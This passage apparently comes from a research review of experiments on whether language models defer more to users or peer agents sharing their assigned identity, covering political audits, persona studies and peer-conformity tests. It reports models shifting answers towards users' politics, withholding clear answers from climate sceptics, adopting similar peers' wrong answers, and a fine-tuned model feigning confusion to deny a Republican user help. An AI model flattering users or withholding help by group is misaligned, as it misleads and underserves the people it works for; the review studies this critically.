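*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 7,500 conversations. Because people seldom introduce themselves with a party label, scripted users revealed their views gradually through small talk before asking a question. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The experiment tested six systems, none with an assigned persona. Two language models scored the answers and counted any answer that set out both sides without endorsing one as a refusal.

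The systems responded very differently when asked about abortion. GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, and its average answer ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative users on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Google's Gemma 4 never took a position. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Grok 4.3 also refused most of the time, but when it answered, its average was about 4 for strongly liberal users and close to 0 for strongly conservative users.

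If the same experiment used a conservative persona and had no comparison run without one, Claude would engage more with conservative users, and Grok would give them strongly conservative answers. Both results would look like in-group favouritism, even though both systems already behaved this way without a persona. Measuring the behaviour without a persona once isn't enough, because it can change with a new release. When Timoneda tested Grok 3 with the same script five months earlier, it adapted to liberals as well as conservatives.

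Climate change is a better test of deference, since the evidence supports one answer. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost the same answer to strong sceptics as to people who accepted the science, with averages less than 0.2 points apart out of 10. Grok's average was 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Gemma's answers stayed close to the scientific consensus, but it took a position in only about half of its answers to sceptics. This lack of candour would not show up in a measure of agreement alone. Every system followed the user on pizza, where nothing was at stake.

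The users in this audit pressed the systems twice for a more direct answer but didn't say that the system was wrong, so the audit can't show how soon a model gives in to an objection. Users also revealed their politics by giving opinions on the same topic they then asked about, so the audit can't separate identity from opinion, which Fu and colleagues do in an experiment covered in the next section.

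### "I am" and "You are"

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) compared giving the user an identity with giving the model one. They gave models 418 policy statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that helps voters compare their views with the parties' positions. Before each statement, the prompt introduced either the user ("I am ...") or the model ("You are ...") as a leading politician, giving the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education.

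The two prompts had nearly the same effect. An earlier version of the work, by Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), gives figures for GPT-3.5. They show how far its answers agreed with the politician's own party, where 100% would be complete agreement:

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
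| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU-CSU (conservative) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

On average, the "I am" wording raised agreement by 8.9 percentage points and the "You are" wording by 8.6. The effect varied widely by model. In the 2025 version, a conservative politician's identity raised agreement with the conservative parties by over 24% in GPT-4o, over 12% in Cohere's Command R+ and just over 2% in Claude 3 Sonnet.

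Batzner and colleagues conclude that the models were adopting whatever political identity appeared in the prompt, and that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for this. Their result undercuts the assumption that a shift towards a user's politics must be an attempt to please the user, since the same shift appears when there is no such user. But a model could move towards the conservative parties because it was playing a conservative when there was no conservative user, and because it was trying to please the user when there was one. Answers limited to "agree", "disagree" and "neutral" can't distinguish these causes. A written review might, because a model trying to please a conservative user could add praise that would serve no purpose if it were only playing a conservative.

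The experiment never used both prompts at once, but its figures can be used to estimate the result. For the conservative politician, the "I am" prompt raised GPT-3.5's agreement with the conservative parties by 8.7 points, and the "You are" prompt raised it by 13.1. If the two effects add up, agreement would reach about 76% when a conservative persona talks to a conservative user, higher than with either identity alone. M would still be zero, so even the highest score in an experiment need not reflect a match effect.

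### Does an assistant without a persona have a side?

An assistant with no assigned persona might still have a political identity. If it leans left, perhaps it treats progressive users as its in-group, in which case an experiment without a persona would still test the effect of a shared identity between model and user.

The models' left leaning is easy to find on questionnaires. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o strongly preferred the Democratic statements, even when told to be "Human" or a "Political Independent". All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned left before the user said anything about themselves. Batzner and colleagues found the same leaning in Germany, where GPT-4o's answers agreed with the Greens 75.8% of the time and with the AfD 34.6%.

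The leaning is much less visible in other settings. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. In Timoneda's own conversations, when the user had revealed nothing, four of the six systems never took a position on abortion and Grok almost never did. Only GPT-5.5 regularly took one, and its answers averaged 6.8, moderately in favour of legal abortion. Questionnaires force a model to choose, so they can reveal a preference that the model would seldom express to a user.

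A model can also lean left without treating progressives as its in-group. If it did treat them that way, it should follow progressives more readily than conservatives, but Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse. By their main measure, the conservative introduction moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one, and the most left-leaning models shifted the most to the right.

This is partly because a model that already gives mostly Democratic answers has little room to move left and plenty to move right. Six models are also too few for the correlation to be strong evidence. But the models seem to have been adapting to the user more than favoring the left, because with the conservative user all six ended up closer to Republicans than to Democrats on most of the questions. A model that favored the left should have shifted less.

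The leaning may itself be partly an adaptation to a presumed audience. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the person behind a questionnaire with no introduction, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic, and the models expected this person to want a Democratic answer. But adaptation probably doesn't explain all of the leaning. Introducing the user as a student doing civics homework made almost no difference, and introducing them as a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers only slightly to the right.

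Even if a model's default leaning isn't an identity, it complicates the comparison with an identity-neutral baseline, though it cancels out of M when every user brings the same material. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, the Democratic persona started close to the baseline and the Republican persona far from it. On political material, a researcher could therefore find that a conservative persona departs much further from the baseline than a liberal one, and mistake the effect of the model's default leaning for a stronger group bias.

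A direct test would have an assistant with no persona review a nonpolitical argument, such as the one about school hours, for a conservative and for a liberal. If the model has a left-leaning identity by default, it should be harsher with the conservative. The nearest existing evidence is from GPT-3.5. When Li and colleagues' simulated users asked for restricted information instead of political arguments, their politics made no significant difference to how often the model refused. Refusing a request differs from criticising an argument, but the result gives no evidence that the model treated users worse for their politics alone.

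## Experiments that cross the model's identity with the user's

Few experiments give an identity to both the model and the user. In the largest, Fu and colleagues found that the model's persona and the user's group each changed the model's political answers a good deal, while their pairing seemed to add little. Two smaller experiments, on romantic companions and on taste in films, point in opposite directions. None of the three experiments reports M, and each differs from an ideal test in ways that could hide a match effect or produce a false one.

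### How the political experiment worked

Fu and colleagues started with 450 policy questions, 15 on each of 30 subjects such as the minimum wage, online speech and foreign aid. GPT-4.1 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. On 93.5% of the questions, American crowd workers agreed with GPT-4.1's labeling of which answer was further left.

GPT-4.1 then turned every question into a short invented news event with evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, low-wage workers' average earnings rise by 20%, and 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas. The model under test had to give an opinion on the event in at most 200 words, without mentioning the user's group. Since the evidence supports both sides, a lean in the answer should come from the model itself or from the prompt's description of the model and the user.

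The system prompt gave the user's identity in a paragraph describing one of nine groups of American voters. The paragraph for Faith and Flag Conservatives covers the group's age, religion, views on abortion and same-sex marriage, support for Donald Trump and reliance on Fox News. It doesn't give the user's view of the minimum wage, but a model could use the other details to guess it. In some cases the user also gave an opinion, written as a first-person argument for one side of the event.

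Three language models acted as judges and scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). They ranked the answers to the neutral version almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on how far answers shifted when the user supplied both an identity and an opinion, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. The judges' average score correlated at 0.63 with ratings by three people on 100 answers of that kind. Scores this noisy are usable as averages over hundreds of events, but give little information about a single answer.

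### Labels and opinions move different models

Fu and colleagues first tested 13 models without a persona. All 13 moved towards the politics of the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The table shows, for three of the models, the gap between the shift towards the right and the shift towards the left:

| Model | Group description only | Opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
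| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it leaned left when the user argued for the right-leaning side, and vice versa. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two columns was −0.76, so the models that responded most to a group description tended to respond least to an opinion. Thirteen models are too few to trust the exact order, but a researcher who looked for identity effects by having users state opinions would probably pick out the wrong models.

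The placement also differed, with the group description in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. Fu and colleagues checked whether this explained the difference by swapping the positions for 30 events. They tested the description in the user's message on Qwen3-32B and the opinion in the system prompt on Llama 3.3 70B. Both still had a clear effect.

A model can move towards a user's group without deferring to the user. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. If they had been deferring to that user, they would have moved left. Both models seem to have responded to the group's typical views instead of the user's argument, which is closer to stereotyping than to sycophancy.

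In these conflicting cases, however, GPT-4.1 had to write opinions in a group's voice that went against the group's usual view, and it did not always succeed. One printed example is supposed to be a right-leaning argument about family leave from a member of the Outsider Left, a young and liberal group. It mentions parents who arranged leave with their employers, but describes this as luck and ends with a call to make paid leave a right. If other opinions have the same flaw, some of the apparent conflicts between group and opinion were not conflicts.

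The judges also flagged particular faults, two of which are closer to a lack of candour than the stance score is. An answer could leave out one side's facts, or it could treat one position as the only defensible one. The rates, averaged over the 13 models, were:

| | Neutral event | Group description | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out one side's facts | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |
| Treated one side as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |

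A description of the user's group was therefore enough to make answers more one-sided, although an opinion had a larger effect. The averages combine models that responded very differently. Across the five policy areas, the group description raised the rate of answers that treated one side as the only defensible one from 28% to 64% in Gemma 4 31B, but lowered it slightly in Llama 3.3 70B, from 20% to 17%. These flags would be a good outcome measure for a test of the match effect, since an answer that omits inconvenient facts fails the user whatever its politics, but the published rates are for models without a persona.

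### Giving the model a persona as well

In the crossed part of the experiment, Fu and colleagues tested whether a persona could help a model resist the influence of a user's politics. They used five of the models and three of the groups: Outsider Left, Stressed Sideliners (in the political centre) and Faith and Flag Conservatives. Each group served as both a persona for the model and an identity for the user, giving nine pairings, three of which matched. The models also answered with no user identity, and with and without an opinion.

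Fu and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in the stance scores each influence explained. In percentages, with the smaller interactions left out, the results were:

| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's persona | 24.9 | 11.2 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| User's identity | 6.4 | 14.5 | 4.2 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| User's opinion | 5.7 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
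| Persona and identity combined | 0.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Unexplained | 61.1 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 66.4 |

The row for persona and identity combined shows their interaction, which is the effect of the pairing beyond the separate effects of each. This interaction is small in every model. Most of the unexplained variation comes from differences between the events.

A second analysis measured how far each answer shifted, in either direction, from the one the same persona gave without information about the user. The persona explained between 0.1% and 1.3% of the variation in the size of these shifts, and every interaction explained less than 3%. Fu and colleagues conclude that a persona determines where a model starts on the political scale but barely changes how far a user can move it.

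This is some evidence that models don't defer more to users who share their identity, but it is weaker than one might conclude from the small numbers.

### Why the stance interaction can miss a match effect

On a political scale, deference is movement towards the user. A conservative user's pull is to the right and a liberal user's is to the left, so the same movement can be deference in one conversation and its opposite in another. The interaction between persona and user identity in the stance scores therefore isn't M, as another set of invented results shows:

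| | No user identity | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative persona | +4 | +6 | +3 |
| Liberal persona | −4 | −3 | −6 |

Each persona moves two points towards a user who shares its politics and one point towards a user who doesn't. If these movements measure deference, M is (2 + 2 − 1 − 1) / 2, or 1 point, and matched users get twice as much deference as mismatched ones. But changing the user from liberal to conservative moves the answer three points to the right under either persona, so the interaction between persona and user is zero.

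When the analysis compares only conservative and liberal users, the interaction measures whether one persona is easier to move than the other, whoever the user is, and not the match effect. The match effect appears in the gap between the two personas. That gap is 8 points when the user has no identity and averages 9 points when the user has one, and the difference is M. A persona-by-identity term can capture this difference only if the analysis counts "no identity" as a user identity, and even then the term mixes the match effect with other patterns.

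The analysis of shift sizes is more informative, because in the invented example it would show shifts of two points in matched pairs and one point in mismatched pairs. However, it counts a movement away from the user the same as a movement towards them. Still, if matched users had pulled the models much further than mismatched users did, this analysis should have shown an interaction between persona and identity.

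A modest effect can look negligible as a share of variance, because variance is based on squared differences. With two personas and two kinds of user, an interaction that explains a share *s* of the variance allows a match effect of up to 2√*s* standard deviations, which is about 0.35 for a share of 3%. The limit is somewhat higher with three personas and three kinds of user.

People in the American experiments that Bond and Smith pooled conformed less to out-groups by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If matching the model's identity to the user's had an effect of that size, it would explain only about 1% of the variance. The comparison is rough because the two standard deviations measure different things, but Fu and colleagues' results are compatible with an effect about as large as the human one. Fu and colleagues note that they did not establish whether their experiment had enough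 data to measure interactions reliably.

### A conservative persona has little room to move right

Another problem is that the scale ends at +10. Suppose the conservative persona starts at +8 and the liberal persona at −8. A conservative user can move the conservative persona by at most 2 points, but could move the liberal persona by up to 18. Even a model strongly inclined to defer to its in-group would shift less in matched pairs than in mismatched ones, making M negative.

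An answer's content can limit how far it shifts, as can the end of the scale. An answer that already makes every conservative argument about the minimum wage has nothing left to add for a conservative reader. The results without personas show something like this. When the user supplied both an identity and an opinion, the average shift was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was smaller than the sum even when the opinion matched the group's usual politics. A persona that shares the user's politics could likewise leave less room for the user's identity to shift the answer.

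If matched pairs' limited room to shift fully explained the near-null result, those pairs should have shifted much less than mismatched ones. The analysis of shift sizes would then have found a large interaction, but it didn't. Either the limit on room and the match effect were both modest, or a real match effect offset the limit. The published shares of variance can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't show an effect's direction.

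The choice of conservative group may also have affected the results. In the tests without a persona, six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, a more moderate group. In these cases, the models tended to analyze the group from the outside instead of adopting its outlook. Faith and Flag Conservatives were the only right-wing group in the crossed part, so a model that responded this way would have produced an unusually weak conservative match.

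The most important limitation is that the models commented on balanced news events, so there was no error to correct and no right answer to abandon. The user never submitted their own work for review or objected to a reply. A model that leans further right for a conservative has changed its slant, which may or may not deprive the user of information they needed. Experiments between agents test deference more directly but don't include a user. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tests whether models adopt wrong answers from their group, and *Truth or Tribe* (2026) sets a peer with a similar persona against one with a dissimilar persona.

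A very large match effect on political slant is therefore unlikely for these five models, though a modest one is possible. The experiment gives almost no evidence about whether a model with a conservative persona would criticize the flaws in a conservative user's argument about school hours less.

### Romantic companions and shared gender

*AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) reports a crossed experiment with right and wrong answers, but in an unusual setting, where models play a user's romantic partner. The system prompt told a model to be the user's husband, wife, boyfriend, girlfriend or partner, and in some versions it also gave the user's role. The user then described something they had done to the model's character, such as preventing it from having money of its own, and the model had to say whether this was abusive. In a parallel set of questions, it had to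 say whether the behaviour was controlling, and the correct answer in both sets was always yes.

The models answered each question once with no hint, once with the user suggesting the right answer and once with the user suggesting a wrong one. A model's susceptibility to influence was the difference in its accuracy after right and wrong suggestions. Grogan and colleagues then scored each persona by the proportional change in susceptibility from the same model without a persona. If a companion's accuracy was 90% after right suggestions and 60% after wrong ones, its susceptibility would be 30 points. If the model's susceptibility without a persona was 20 points, the companion would be 50% more susceptible, which gives a score of 0.5. A score of zero means that the persona made no difference.

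The persona's gender alone had an effect in the Llama 3 models, where male companions were generally the most susceptible and female companions the least. The user's gender also mattered, most clearly when male companions judged controlling behaviour. In that case, they were much less susceptible to male users than to female users or users whose gender the prompt did not mention. Grogan and colleagues describe lower influence in same-gender pairs as a general pattern in this experiment, which is the opposite of greater deference to users who share the model's assigned identity.

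Male companions deferred to users of unstated gender about as readily as to women, so the difference seems to arise because they deferred less to men rather than more to women.

The companion experiment is weak evidence about the effect of shared group membership. A male companion with a male user is a gay couple, and what a model has learned about how husbands treat wives, or how gay men treat each other, could easily outweigh any sense of belonging to the same group. In a romance, the person of the other gender is also hardly an outsider. A nurse persona advising another nurse would be a better parallel to the school example.

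The measure is also flawed because it doesn't separate harmful deference from helpful deference. The accuracy without a hint cancels out of the formula, so a companion that improves from 60% to 90% after right suggestions and ignores wrong ones gets the same score as one that falls from 90% to 60% after wrong suggestions and ignores right ones.

The evidence is also thin. Grogan and colleagues used fewer than 30 situations and usually ran each prompt about three times. They tested whether susceptibility differed significantly from the version without a persona, but not whether it differed between same-gender and mixed pairs. The older Llama 2 models often declined to answer, and one left around 90% of the questions about abuse unanswered. The breakdown by user therefore relies on Llama 3, which is also old by now. The result is best taken as a reminder that the sign of M can't be assumed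 and may depend on what kind of relationship a shared identity implies.

### A shared taste in films

The most suggestive evidence for a match effect comes from a small training project with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The system prompt gave the model a strong liking for a film genre, such as horror or romantic comedy. The user either shared this liking or disliked the genre, then gave a view on an unrelated philosophical question. Before training, the model agreed with 83.5% of the users who shared its taste and 72.0% of those who disliked the genre.

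A gap of 11.5 points would be substantial, and it appeared on philosophical questions unrelated to films. Both conditions used the same questions, so differences in the material can't explain the gap. But each condition had only 100 questions. If each consisted of 100 independent answers, chance alone could produce a gap of about 11 points in either direction, so the result is on the edge of statistical significance. Repeated runs and the use of the same questions would narrow that margin somewhat.

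A more serious problem is that the mismatched users were always negative. The model always liked the genre, so users who shared its taste were enthusiastic about the genre and users who didn't were hostile to it. The model may simply be more agreeable after an enthusiastic remark, or answer "disagree" more often after a negative one. Either tendency would produce the gap even if the model's own taste had no effect.

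In the notation used for M, the project had one kind of persona, A, who likes horror films, and two kinds of user, a, who also likes them, and b, who dislikes them. It measured D(A,a) and D(A,b), but not the two rates for a persona that dislikes horror films, for which b would be the match. If the model agreed more with b than with a when given that persona, the case for a match effect would be much stronger. Alternatively, every user could express a liking, some for horror and others for romantic comedy, and the model could be given each taste in turn.

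Liking the same films is also a similarity rather than membership of a named group, a distinction Spears draws from the minimal-group experiments. Even if the gap had been reliable, it would not have shown whether a label alone, such as "conservative", has the same effect.

### Training a model to take sides

The project mainly aimed to find out whether a model that learns to favour some users for a trivial reason will then favour its own side in general. The answer bears on how a match effect might arise. If training on fruit preferences were enough to make a model partisan in politics, a developer could cause this partisanship by accident, for example by using training data in which assistants are warmer to users who share their tastes.

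In the first experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 4,000 examples. In each example, the model had a favourite fruit, and a user who loved or hated that fruit gave an opinion on politics or language technology research. The correct response was to agree with users who loved the fruit and disagree with users who hated it.

The researchers had the untrained model write the examples. When they asked it to agree with users about politics, 95.4% of its attempts were usable, compared with only 39.0% when they asked it to disagree with users about language technology. The comparison isn't clean because the subjects differed as well as the instructions, but the figures fit the idea that approval training makes it hard for a model to contradict users.

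The model learned the rule for fruit. But when the researchers switched the preference to film genres and the questions to philosophy, its agreement rates were not significantly different from the untrained model's in either condition. Because they changed both at once, it isn't clear which change the model failed to generalize to. It might have applied the rule to film preferences on political questions, for instance.

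They also tried having the model disagree in three-quarters of the examples. This time it did not learn the rule, even for fruit. It disagreed more with everyone, and its agreement on the philosophy questions fell from 83.5% to 69.0% with users who shared its taste in films and from 72.0% to 67.0% with those who did not. The gap between them shrank from 11.5 points to 2, even though every example still paired agreement with a shared preference and disagreement with an opposed one. A stable tendency to side with like-minded users should have persisted under these conditions, so the result is another reason to doubt the original gap.

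The second experiment tested helpfulness instead of agreement. The researchers trained the model on 12,000 examples of answering multiple-choice questions. It learned to answer properly when users shared its taste in fruit or mentioned something irrelevant about themselves, and to hedge or refuse when their taste conflicted with its own. The researchers then made the model a Democratic Party supporter and the user a Republican. Asked which of four numbers was the smallest prime ending in 5, the trained model noted that 5 is prime and ends in 5, but claimed to be confused and said it didn't know.

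This kind of transfer is more troubling because the question had one easy answer and the user's politics were irrelevant to it. This result also has the least evidence. The researchers judged it by reading examples and did not count how often it happened, and the model's refusals sometimes contained hints of the right answer. They tested only one model of modest size, so larger models might generalise either more or less.

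The transfer depended heavily on how the prompt described the user. The model withheld its help when the prompt called the user a Republican, but not when it only listed traits that are common among Republicans. Users rarely mention their party when they ask about unrelated topics such as prime numbers, which would limit the harm in ordinary conversation. But the label in this experiment was in a user profile inside the system prompt, and a chatbot with a memory feature could keep a user's party in a similar profile for months after the user mentioned it once.

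## Experiments between agents with personas

Some experiments replace the user with a second language model agent that has its own persona. The researcher tells the first agent who is speaking, keeps the speaker's message the same and changes only the identities. Researchers can easily run every pairing many times, often on questions with a known answer. In the notation for M, D(A,b) becomes the rate at which an agent with persona A adopts the position of an agent with persona b. These experiments measure conformity between peers, so they are only indirect evidence about deference to users, but they give the most consistent positive results so far.

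### The same argument from different speakers

In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) gave pairs of agents either a race (White, Black, Asian or Hispanic) or a gender (woman, man, trans woman, trans man or non-binary) and tested every combination. In the persuasion task, one agent started with a position on a contested claim, such as whether police officers should have to wear body cameras, and the other argued against it. Models wrote the opening statements and arguments in advance, so a Black speaker and a White speaker made the same case. Li and colleagues removed claims about race or gender, leaving 854 claims.

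In the joint problem-solving task, two agents start with different answers to a graduate-level science question, one right and one wrong. Each then reads the other's reasoning and can revise its answer.

The conformity rate is the share of cases in which an agent adopts the other's position after one exchange. The table compares the average over all pairs of personas with the average over pairs that share a persona:

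| | Same race | All races | Same gender | All genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 64.0% | 71.8% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.0% | 33.7% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.2% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 72.3% |
| **Problem-solving** | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 86.5% | 84.6% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.6% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 54.7% |

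The difference between same-persona pairs and different-persona pairs is M, calculated for four or five groups instead of two. Differences in how stubborn or persuasive the personas are still cancel out.

The published averages may understate M, because Li and colleagues do not specify whether "all pairs" includes same-persona pairs. If it does, those pairs make up a quarter of the race average and a fifth of the gender average, so the true M is 4/3 of the value calculated from the table for race and 5/4 of it for gender. For race in the persuasion task, M would rise from 5.8 to 7.7 points for GPT-4o, from 12.3 to 16.4 for Gemini and from 3.3 to 4.4 for DeepSeek-V3.

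On either reading, all six gaps in the persuasion task are positive. In problem-solving, four of the six are about 2 points or less, one is 5.7 points, and the one for Gemini and race is negative. GPT-4o adopted the other agent's answer about 85% of the time whoever gave it, which left little room for identity to matter, but there was plenty of room with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3. The gaps are probably smaller in problem-solving because a science question gives the agent something to check, while a claim about body cameras depends more on judgment. Cohen's students likewise relied on party labels where the right answer was open to dispute.

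The persuasion task probably inflated the conformity rates by requiring the agent to state its position without giving reasons. Li and colleagues added this rule because, without it, Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever changed their positions in the first round. A chatbot that explains its answers might give way less often to everyone, and the gap could shrink too.

The pattern persisted in longer conversations. Over five rounds, White agents in all three models persuaded other White agents more often than they persuaded Black agents. This comparison varies only the listener's race, so on its own the difference could mean that White agents were easier to persuade regardless of who was speaking.

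### Some speakers persuade everyone better

Li and colleagues also measured how persuasive each persona was to an agent with no persona at all. On race, the listener changed its position this often:

| Speaker's persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 38.3% | 75.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 34.6% | 72.5% |
| Black | 77.5% | 47.5% | 82.1% |
| Hispanic | 76.3% | 40.2% | 79.2% |
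| Asian | 78.7% | 42.8% | 79.4% |

All three models trusted White speakers least, even though the arguments were identical. They also gave way to men less often than to women.

GPT-4o's general 11-point preference for Black speakers over White ones could therefore look like in-group loyalty in an experiment that used only Black listeners. Conversely, if a White persona followed White and Black speakers equally often, a researcher might conclude that shared race made no difference, when it had actually offset the general preference for Black speakers.

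This distrust affected how often agents reached the right answer. Among GPT-4o's discussions of science questions that ended in agreement, 57.7% settled on the right answer when a White agent started with it and a Black agent started with the wrong one, compared with 66.7% when the roles were reversed. The difference was larger in Gemini (50.5% against 67.3%) and DeepSeek-V3 (61.1% against 76.1%).

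*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) also tested personas that differ in rank, pairing senior and junior roles such as head chef and sous chef, or justice and lawyer. In all six models, the senior agent persuaded the junior one more often than the reverse. The gap ranged from 1.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 70B to 6.4 in Phi-3-Medium. In GPT-5, the senior agent's persuasion rate was 18.2% and the junior agent's was 15.7%.

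Swapping the speakers also swapped the listeners, so the experiment doesn't show whether senior speakers are more convincing or junior listeners give way more easily. It also doesn't test shared identity. Vijjini and colleagues ran conversations between two agents with the same role, such as two principals, but used them only to study style. Running the persuasion test on those pairs would have separated the effects of rank from the effect of sharing a role.

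When groups differ in status, the effect of status could be mistaken for an effect of shared identity. A model that treats doctors as more authoritative than nurses will favour doctors under any persona, and when the persona is also a doctor, this could look like deference to a shared identity.

### A similar peer against a dissimilar one

*Truth or Tribe* makes an agent with a persona choose between two peers. The agent first answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees the question again with the answers of a similar peer and a dissimilar peer, in random order, and gives a final answer. In the main test, the peers give different wrong answers, so neither deserves more trust on that question.

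The personas come from a large collection of invented Americans. For each one, a model writes six variants, ranging from "completely unrelated" (0) to "almost same" (1) in steps of 0.2. The three most similar variants count as in-group and the other three as out-group. The similarity gap between the in-group and out-group peers therefore ranges from 0.2, when their levels are 0.6 and 0.4, to 1, when they are 1 and 0.

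The outcome is the Tribe Coefficient. Among cases where the subject was right on its own, it is the rate at which the subject adopts the similar peer's wrong answer minus the rate at which it adopts the dissimilar peer's. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions across many subjects, the coefficients were as follows, in percentage points:

| Similarity gap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
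| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −2.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 35.5 |

The rise is steep and also appears on other question sets, though less smoothly. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, GPT-4o's coefficient went from −1.2 to 10.0. Some of the larger figures come from very few trials. On GPQA, the coefficients and accuracies at the widest gap are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests there were only 23 trials.

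A further test gave one of the peers the right answer. At the widest similarity gap on MMLU-Pro, the subject's final answer was correct this often:

| Who gave the right answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither peer | 52.8% | 61.5% | 28.1% |
| The dissimilar peer | 58.0% | 60.2% | 49.8% |
| The similar peer | 87.0% | 86.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 barely benefited when the dissimilar peer gave the right answer and the similar peer contradicted it. Qwen3-8B did benefit, but much less than when the similar peer was right. At the narrowest gap, it hardly mattered which peer was right, with GPT-4o scoring 71.9% in one case and 72.9% in the other.

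These tests force a choice between rivals, which a chatbot talking to one user doesn't face. The test with a single peer is a closer comparison. The peer is either similar or dissimilar to the subject and gives the same wrong answer in both cases. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer from a similar peer 38.3% of the time and from a dissimilar one 30.8% of the time. The figures were 34.6% and 29.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and 75.5% and 72.6% for Qwen3-8B.

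Across three models and six question sets, all 18 of these gaps favoured the similar peer, but they averaged only 5 points. The single-peer test pools peers at every level of similarity, so this average can't be fairly compared with the 20 points or more at the widest gap. Still, the effect seems considerably smaller when nobody offers a competing answer.

### Does similarity signal expertise?

A subject might follow a similar peer because that peer seems to know more about the question. In an example prompt from *Truth or Tribe*, the subject is a software engineer who values logical reasoning. The similar peer is a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking, and the dissimilar peer is an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. On most exam questions, a subject with no persona would probably side with the data scientist too.

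The peers also give no arguments, and the prompt forbids the subject from reasoning before it answers. The subject can therefore tell the supporters of the two wrong answers apart only by their persona descriptions.

If the collection contains enough artists, some subjects will be artists with engineers as their dissimilar peers, and differences in credibility will partly cancel out. But the design doesn't ensure this, and a model asked for a "completely unrelated" persona may tend to invent people who sound less academic. Breaking down the results by the subject's occupation would help, because if artists followed other artists over data scientists on physics questions, expertise would be a very unlikely reason.

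Hiding the peers' personas brought the Tribe Coefficient close to zero on MMLU-Pro. *Truth or Tribe* treats this as confirmation that identity drives the effect. The drop rules out a fault such as always preferring the first answer listed, but the coefficient would also have dropped if the subject had been using the personas to judge expertise, because the subject can't tell the data scientist from the artist without the descriptions.

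GPT-4o tended to rely more on similarity in subjects it knew less about. Across the 57 subjects of another exam set, MMLU, its accuracy when working alone correlated at −0.70 with its Tribe Coefficient. *Truth or Tribe* interprets this as falling back on group loyalty under mental strain. The correlation fits informational influence equally well, since an agent that doesn't know an answer has more reason to consider who might know it.

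The preference for similar peers also appeared in a task with no definite right answer, where peers offered information that strengthened or weakened a hypothesis. *Truth or Tribe* concludes from this that the bias can't be a rational way of reducing uncertainty. That doesn't follow, because people and models can be uncertain about what a piece of evidence implies even when the task has no definite right answer.

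The experiment on race and gender is better evidence against a pure expertise explanation. Neither trait is much of a guide to what someone knows about police body cameras, yet sharing it raised conformity in all three models. If agents had been looking for expertise, the effect should have been larger on science questions than on contested claims, but it was mostly smaller. The system prompt did tell each agent to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which could lead the model to treat race and gender as bearing on competence. Agents may also assume that someone of the same race has similar values, which would be a reason to trust that person's judgment on a contested claim.

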